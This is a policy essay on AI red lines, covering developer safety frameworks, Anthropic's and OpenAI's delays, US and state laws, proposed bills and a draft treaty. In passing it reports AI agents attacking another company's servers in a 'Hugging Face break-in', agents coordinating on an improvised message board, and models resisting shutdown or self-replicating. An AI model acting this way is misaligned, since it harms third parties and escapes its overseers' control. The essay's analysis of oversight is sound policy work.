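If *H* is 99 times *C*, a 1% chance of a crossing is enough to justify acting. Extra security for a few months has a small *C* and is reversible, so a trigger line that requires it can reasonably apply in almost every doubtful case. A permanent ban has a far larger *C*, so justifying one requires a higher *q* for the same *H*.

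The rule would also tell people less if it applied to everything. No finite number of failures can prove that a general-purpose model lacks an ability, so every capable model would count as having crossed every line, and governments could no longer tell which ones deserved attention. Mowshowitz's view of GPT-6.2's skill in biology is typical of the hard cases. He doubts that the model belongs in OpenAI's highest danger category, but he isn't confident enough to rule it out.

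The rule becomes workable if regulators say in advance what evidence is enough to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the line. They might require 300 failed attempts at the task, with the best available tools and a generous budget, run by evaluators whom the developer doesn't choose. The clearance would also need to expire. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a clearance based on today's tools might be valid for about three months, and a review as long as METR's at Anthropic would take nearly all of that time.

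## What developers do when they reach their own lines

Developers could easily keep their own red lines as long as no model came near them. The UK government announced that the companies that made the Seoul commitments in 2024 would publish their thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. The companies also promised to give up any model whose risks they couldn't reduce enough. That promise had no exception for a company whose rivals broke it, and no penalty for breaking it. Models have since reached some of the companies' thresholds, so what the companies did can now be compared with what they promised.

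### What the policies require now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", for each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At "Critical", OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them. An internal safety group advises the company's leaders on whether the safeguards are good enough, but the leaders can reject its advice.

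OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Even with these conditions, the minimum level of protection still depends on the least careful company.

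Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, relies on safety cases, which are written arguments that the remaining risk is acceptable. When a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, managers must approve a safety case before general release. The revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research skills. Google DeepMind also warned in 2025 that it might not follow its own protocols if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

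Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still requires the company to delay, but only in some competitive situations and only once a model can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

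| Anthropic's position | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Every competitor at this level can show strong safeguards | Yes, until its own are at least as good |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply | No, but it must make a significant effort to match it |
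| A close competitor can't show that its models are safe | No |

The policy doesn't list the last situation, so no duty applies to it. But that situation worries Anthropic most and is probably the most common, since leading developers are usually only months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

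### How Anthropic rewrote its duties

Anthropic's main reason for the 2026 rewrite was competition. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

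The timing can be read less generously. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. This means Anthropic gave up its promise to pause just as the promise was becoming likely to constrain it. That doesn't prove bad faith, because the argument about competitors also becomes more pressing as models become more dangerous.

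Earlier changes were smaller, and Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each. In October 2024 it decided that early signs of self-replication would lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought those abilities justified them. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, arguing that frequent deadlines produced hurried tests. It had missed the old deadline by three days. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

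On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed its stricter security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it sold under that standard. Anthropic explained that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, and that the main danger was many outsiders getting past its safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic can't expect people outside the company to take this explanation on trust when it changed the requirement only a week before it applied.

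The most important duty Anthropic dropped was the one that required it to stop, but it has also added duties, most of which require it to explain itself. It must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and since April 2026 an independent trust that helps govern the company can demand an outside review.

In July 2026 Anthropic also changed what counts as crossing the research threshold. One way to cross it is for overall progress to double in speed, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If AI did most of the research but the overall pace stayed the same because human ideas were running out, Anthropic would not count that as a crossing, since it would expect progress to continue steadily rather than accelerate. This is reasonable for a line against runaway acceleration, but it would miss the danger that people no longer understand research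 they mostly leave to machines.

Under this wording, the overall pace counts, so METR's central estimate puts Anthropic just short of the line. If Anthropic crossed it, the company would have to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. It would have to stop only in the first two situations in the table.

### What OpenAI did when Astra became critical

OpenAI's rule for a "Critical" model was first tested in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. A model reaches this level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

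OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It later paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold by 18 August, as was the company's largest planned training run of this kind. Other Astra workloads had continued or resumed under stricter controls.

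OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first "Critical" model and declared the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. The release decision came 25 days after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on the meaning of "halt further development". The company never stopped all work on Astra. But the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI could argue that the work it allowed already met those safeguards. A critic could answer that OpenAI was specifying the safeguards while the work continued. Both readings fit the text, and that ambiguity is a defect in a rule meant for an emergency.

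OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document when Astra arrived. So the people deciding what would count as safe enough already had a finished, valuable model that depended on their decision. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor. About one attempt in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, and other safeguards had to catch it. The framework sets no numerical threshold that outsiders could use to judge whether this is enough.

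Still, the line led OpenAI to delay parts of its research, restrict access to a product and begin monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the uses it covers, so a competitor that skipped this precaution could run more AI on the same chips. OpenAI paused training again in September, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

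### Delays that no line required

Anthropic's first well-documented delay came in February 2025, when its safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to release, might help people make biological weapons. The company was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordered more testing. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg reporting.

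In 2026 Anthropic held back a much stronger model, Mythos, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post.

On 30 November Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, but would now wait until January, at least six weeks later than planned. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, WPXI).

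The delay postpones the danger by much less. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is unsurprising, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors keep training. On these figures, Anthropic loses two or three weeks for each day that dangerous capabilities are put off. The estimate doesn't capture the value of better security, which was the purpose of the delay, but it shows that a delay by one company gives everyone else little extra time.

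Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. The wait gives staff two weeks to find problems before the model can influence its successor. But METR took 11 weeks just to assess how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and some flaws will take longer than two weeks to find. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

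Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins. But there is some independent reason to believe in the delay, because Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day regardless.

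None of these decisions followed automatically from a threshold. After the February 2025 warning, Anthropic delayed a model that turned out not to have crossed one, and its 2026 policy didn't require the wait before pretraining. OpenAI had a written duty to halt but carried on with part of the work. A company's policy is therefore a poor guide to when it will slow down. Its managers' judgement, and how much loss they think the company can bear, probably matter more.

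### The White House accord

Outside auditors could at least check what companies do. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's name for AI), a two-page set of voluntary commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors oversees the results.

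The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies and the government agreed on the first ones. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a first board committee review. The agreed deadlines don't include one for an auditor to finish.

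The auditors will arrive a month before the standards are due, and each company will write its own standards. An auditor can report whether a company follows its standards, but will have little basis for objecting that they are weak. None of the accord's four layers sets a capability at which development must stop, so in this respect it is less demanding than the Seoul commitments. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

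Outside auditing could still help. In August, an auditor with good access could have told the public which work OpenAI had continued on Astra and whether that work met the new requirements. But companies would have to let auditors publish what they find, and a company that hires its own auditor can usually choose a lenient one.

### Whether a worried developer should stop alone

Some people think nobody should build something that might kill everyone, even with better safeguards. In their view, a company that believes the danger is real must stop, even if its competitors won't, and its employees should resign and warn the public.

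The blogger Scott Alexander calls this strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and argues against it. He supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. Without one, he argues, humanity's survival will depend on whether the companies that build powerful AI take alignment seriously. A unilateral stop would remove the companies that do, and resignations would remove the most careful staff from the rest. Alexander puts the overall risk of catastrophe at about 25%. He thinks a really well-run effort without a global pause would have at least a 90% chance of success.

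Zvi Mowshowitz lays out this argument and responds to it. He agrees that people should prepare for the failure of a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he rejects the excuse that someone else will build the dangerous system anyway. He argues that stopping is the obvious default and that a developer needs an extremely good reason to continue. He also argues that although it would hurt if everyone careful left at once, one more person or company leaving might help. People who leave and explain why can make a global pause more likely, and a slower race gives everyone more time.

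The two men also disagree about how well the careful companies would do. Mowshowitz can easily see the risk exceeding 90% even if those companies stayed in the race, though he is very unsure. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Alexander that it was "extremely wild" to expect one group to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months.

Much of this disagreement can be written as a comparison of risks. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if the careful developer stays in the race, *s* the risk if it leaves and the others carry on, and *p* the risk under a general pause. If *g* is the chance that its departure leads to a general pause, leaving lowers the risk when

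*g* > (*s* − *r*) / (*s* − *p*).

If *r* is 25%, *s* is 30% and *p* is 5%, the developer should leave only if it has more than a 20% chance of bringing about a pause, which is a lot to expect from one company. If its presence lowers the risk by just one point, so that *s* is 26%, a chance of about 5% is enough. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how people who agree about the danger can disagree about stopping, because they may differ about how much safer the careful company makes the race.

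Staying in the race could make it more dangerous. Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that its good practices spread, because other companies copy whatever attracts employees and customers. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a leading developer also pushes its competitors to build more powerful AI, and that a company could set a good example from second place. If he is right that the pressure does more harm than the example does good, *s* is lower than *r*, and leaving is better even with no hope of a pause.

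Alexander's case against stopping with no plan for what happens next is stronger than the case for it. But his reasoning doesn't justify everything a careful company does. It gives Anthropic a reason to stay close enough to the front to influence others and do useful safety research. It gives much less reason to be first, and almost none to rush a release when a delay of a few weeks would still leave the company near the front.

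### How much a company will give up

Competition seems to let developers take precautions that cause weeks of delay or use a share of their computing. Within those limits, a self-imposed line can help by making staff look for a danger, giving them grounds to object and showing the public what to ask about. None of the leading developers has announced that it permanently abandoned a model for crossing a line. Under their policies, most could continue if a careless rival were close behind.

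On 30 November OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass people, citing the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as one reason. The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. One proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, Amodei promised that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

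Both promises depend on the judgement of people whose companies would lose a great deal by keeping them. No company can solve that problem alone, but each could make its own line harder to move, for example by promising not to weaken its policy for a model already in training. Under such a promise, Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against sophisticated insiders or delay its release, even if it relaxed that requirement for later models.

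## Writing red lines into national law

A company that stops at its own red line can lose its position to a competitor that carries on. A law can bind both companies, give outsiders the right to inspect what they do, and penalise those that break the rule. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, thinks voluntary rules can't last because the industry faces "too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

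If the law required every developer to monitor its models as OpenAI monitors Astra, a competitor could no longer legally save computing power by skipping the monitoring.

The best-known laws in force do part of this job, but none of them contains a true prohibition aimed at existential risk.

### What the laws in force require

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned practices such as social scoring, harmful manipulation and scraping photographs from the internet to build facial-recognition databases. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans may slow the accumulative harm that Kasirzadeh describes. But they restrict what people do with AI, so a developer could build a superintelligence without breaking any of them.

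For models that pose systemic risk, the Act instead requires developers to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 Code of Practice explains how. Companies that sign it set their own limits on acceptable risk and promise not to proceed with a model that exceeds them. As Schwab and colleagues point out, the code binds only its signatories. But under the Act itself, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information and test a model, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model and can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

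California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must address catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. In February 2026, the law didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. It only requires a company that makes such a change to publish the revised framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

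New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, and the final version left that prohibition out.

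CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on laws of this kind, which require companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. One advantage is that legislators can write these laws without knowing where the danger begins. But a company can comply by setting an easy threshold, and the fines are small. Both states cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which the smallest company these rules cover earns in less than 18 hours.

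### What other governments have banned

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources and found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. They extracted the provisions on risk assessment, model testing, prohibitions and incident reporting, and recorded where a full search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

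Of the 127 prohibitions the researchers found, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect.

Few national red lines deal with the most serious dangers. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on AI helping with weapons of mass destruction and none on AI being able to carry out cyberattacks. Loss of control comes up more often, but each government describes it differently. Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates says AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales calls for a working kill switch and limits on self-replication, and India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions.

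Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% don't mention how anyone would detect a breach. Of the rest, most rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14% (about eight prohibitions) name someone else to do it. Absolute bans, the strictest rules, omit a way of detecting breaches most often (27 of 39). Many of these bans are in criminal statutes or ethics charters, which depend on complaints or ordinary police work.

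This body of law is a poor basis for red lines on capability. Police can enforce a ban on using AI to make a weapon by finding the person who did it. To enforce a ban on models that could help make one, someone has to test each model before release. That requires a capability threshold, access to the model and the power to stop the developer. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and can't order changes.

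The study probably makes the law look a little weaker than it is, because Schwab and colleagues left out military and national-security rules, many of which are secret, and general laws that don't address this kind of AI. Making a biological weapon, for example, is already a serious crime in most countries, with or without a chatbot's help. But those laws punish the person who makes the weapon, and usually not the developer of the chatbot.

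### Bills that would forbid or block a model

Several bills in the US Congress would go further than any law in force. They differ most in how early the government could step in.

| Bill | When the government could step in | What it could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before development starts | Ban superintelligence outright and pause other advanced development until rules exist | Introduced in September |
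| MONITOR Act | Before release | Withhold approval | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | When a model poses a serious and immediate danger | Stop the model; the government could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a serious incident | Order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee since July |

Sanders and Casar's ban is by far the strictest. According to their summary, a new cabinet-level department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies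 could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The penalties also cover attempts to break the ban, so prosecutors wouldn't have to wait until a superintelligence existed. That matters because, as Barnett argues, a developer can't prove it has deleted every copy of a finished model. An attempt is usually hard to prove because it depends on intent, but several companies have publicly said they want to build superintelligence.

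Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December.

The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. The outline released by Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), includes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. Transformer reports that the later draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If AI models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in that time.

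The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine for each day of defiance would equal about two weeks' revenue from the system.

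Sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have applied to that incident. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Most of the agents in the break-in ran on an unreleased model, and they were taking part in a test.

The bills already introduced will lapse when a new Congress convenes in January unless they pass first. Sanders plans to reintroduce his, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 56 seats Democrats would need at least four Republican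 votes.

President Trump could also veto a bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes his hostility to anything that might hinder the industry. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill with Republican sponsors has a much better chance of this than the superintelligence ban, which not every AI safety campaigner supported. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

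### A ban or a speed limit

On 30 November Amodei proposed a different kind of law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he sets out five principles for legislation, which would slow development without stopping it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

- Developers would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
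- The government, or testers it approves, would examine the models. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A regulator could extend the wait.
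- Models that reached a set level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

The waiting period would limit how quickly successive generations of models could be built. If each generation depended on the one before, OpenAI's "Critical" pace of one generation every four weeks would be impossible. People would also have time to study a model before it helped build its successor.

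The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has criticised the 14-day version that Anthropic is trying out. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing down a little doesn't help much if the driver can't see the edge. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. If developers waited *w* days after each of *n* generations, the waits would add at most

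*n* × *w* days.

With six generations, 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei has said that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Häggström's objection is therefore strong against Anthropic's experiment but weaker against the law Amodei wants. Both totals are upper limits because developers could keep working with older models and human researchers during each wait. They might also split one large advance into several smaller ones, none big enough to trigger a wait.

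Casar answered Amodei the same day: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." The best argument for such a ban is Miotti's argument for a compute cap, that nobody can reliably tell which models are safe. For the same reason, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think approving models one at a time is bound to fail, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

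Amodei thinks a ban or pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes developers can build AI safely, wants people to have its benefits, and fears that authoritarian states would otherwise build it first. He says a slowdown is worthwhile only if companies use the time to improve their security, alignment, testing and understanding of what happens inside their models.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether that work will succeed in time. If tests improve during each waiting period, regulators may eventually have good reason to approve more powerful models, but if tests keep falling behind, as they have during 2026, waiting only postpones the catastrophe. Amodei's proposal allows for this in its fifth principle, which would let the authorities stop a model that failed to meet the standards. But that would work as a red line only if a developer that couldn't prove its model safe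 had to stop. A law that combined that rule with the waiting period would give Miotti and Casar much of what they want without banning superintelligence forever.

### Seeing inside the companies

A compute cap and a waiting period require different monitoring. To enforce a cap like Miotti's, inspectors can start with the large data centres where developers train their models. Enforcing a waiting period depends on facts outsiders can't see, such as the day training ended and which model wrote the code for an experiment. Anthropic's version of the waiting period also exempts safety and security research, so someone would have to look at individual projects to tell that research apart from work on capabilities.

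NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside Anthropic, with access to its offices, systems and internal risk assessments. They could investigate incidents, examine how the company trains its models and publish their findings, with limited exceptions for security and confidentiality. Anthropic has promised them desks, badges and laptops, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made a similar commitment.

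Such evaluators might have made a difference at OpenAI in July. They could have asked why the company was running its tests without the monitors that read models' reasoning, and told the public about the earlier warnings. But a company that invites evaluators in can usually ask them to leave. Schiff therefore argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require independent monitors at every company.

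Much of the danger may arise before release. A model that a company uses only for its own research can speed up self-improvement or, like most of the agents in July, attack someone else's servers. If a law requires approval only at release, the approval would come too late to prevent either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups have asked the Senate to require independent evaluation before internal deployment as well.

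SB 53 already makes large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Two proposals in Congress would add to this:

- Representative Lori Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, as Lau and colleagues report. She has released a summary but no full text, and Transformer notes that the new version sets no binding safety standards.
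- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct a federal testing centre to track how well AI can do AI research by itself, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

Schwab and colleagues cite research finding that neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules require companies to report near misses, or to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. This is a serious weakness in laws meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe, because near misses are the only warnings anyone can safely learn from. OpenAI had at least two near misses in the weeks before the break-in, when its staff found agents using an improvised message board.

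A developer that meant to break a ban wouldn't report it, so inspectors would depend more on employees willing to speak up. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Proposals in Congress would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide. Whistleblower protections are especially useful against secret projects, since even a small team has members who might change their minds.

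### Overreach

Critics of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act worry that it would outlaw products people already use, and its broad definitions give them good reason. The pause would also last until a new department had opened, hired experts and written its rules, so a government that didn't want AI development to resume could leave the department without staff. Casar replies that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. He also argues that no other industry lets companies rely on voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk.

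A law can limit the government's power by requiring it to prove danger before it acts. Anthropic's lobbyists circulated a draft in October that would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but by the time anyone could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, the safety margin would be gone. It would be better to let regulators halt a model briefly on weaker evidence, and require stronger evidence in court to extend the halt. Companies could lose a few weeks to a mistaken order, but the public would be less likely to face an irreversible danger.

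### Capture

Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee. Westover and Sheffield warn that Amodei's plan could produce "safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerous practices with official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but thinks people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying. The October draft is the only federal bill he knows Anthropic has supported, and he says it contained none of the measures Amodei's essay recommends. Anthropic has since said it would revise part of the draft.

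Working inside a company may make this worse. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has long placed examiners in large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and he found its staff too deferential to the banks. One employee told him they had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks.

Good rules can reduce the risk that evaluators become lenient toward the companies they review. US nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants but limit how long they stay at any one site. A law on AI could do the same with evaluators, and could have the government choose them and pay them from a levy on the industry. Evaluators should also be free to publish their findings without the company's permission, so that other experts could spot a lenient review.

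A flat ban has the advantage of leaving regulators fewer decisions for companies to influence. But someone would still have to decide which systems counted as superintelligence, and companies would lobby hard over that decision. A simple limit on training compute is harder to interpret loosely, although companies would also lobby for a higher limit.

### Development moving abroad

Companies could respond to a strict law by moving abroad, or foreign competitors could overtake them. Casar says some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

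A company couldn't escape every law by moving abroad. The AI Act applies to developers anywhere if they offer their models in the EU. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much this achieves. Some researchers expect companies to sell the same model everywhere and just prepare extra documents for Europe. Others think the Code of Practice requires changes to the model itself, so it is cheaper to follow the code worldwide. Extra documents wouldn't satisfy a ban on training a dangerous model. If the United States banned the sale of products based on such a model, a company that moved would have to give up American customers as well as its existing data centres.

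A domestic law can't stop a foreign company that doesn't need the American market. According to the Los Angeles Times, Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control and argues that if Ronald Reagan could negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev, Trump can negotiate with China's president, Xi Jinping. His bill would make an international ban on superintelligence official US policy and use export controls to support it.

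Until there is an agreement, how much a country gives up by acting alone depends on how far ahead it is. In September Trump told the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If he is right, American developers could wait 60 to 90 days between model generations for some time before they lost the lead. They would lose it much sooner with an open-ended pause.

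## Agreeing, verifying and enforcing red lines between states

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would have to fall behind, but each would need to know that the other had slowed down and have some way to respond if it hadn't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from November 2025, describes in detail how this could work. Barnett and three colleagues at MIRI wrote it as a starting point for negotiators. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

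### What the draft forbids

The draft bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so anyone who exceeds the draft's training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and accusers don't have to prove intent.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No oversight |
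| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

The main limit is the same as Miotti's and about a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using them, since many are free to download and nobody could recall every copy. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop developers from greatly improving them.

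A technical body could tighten the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. This process would be far quicker than the EU's for updating its compute threshold, but a country that benefited from a looser limit could use its veto to restore it within a month.

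### Finding the chips

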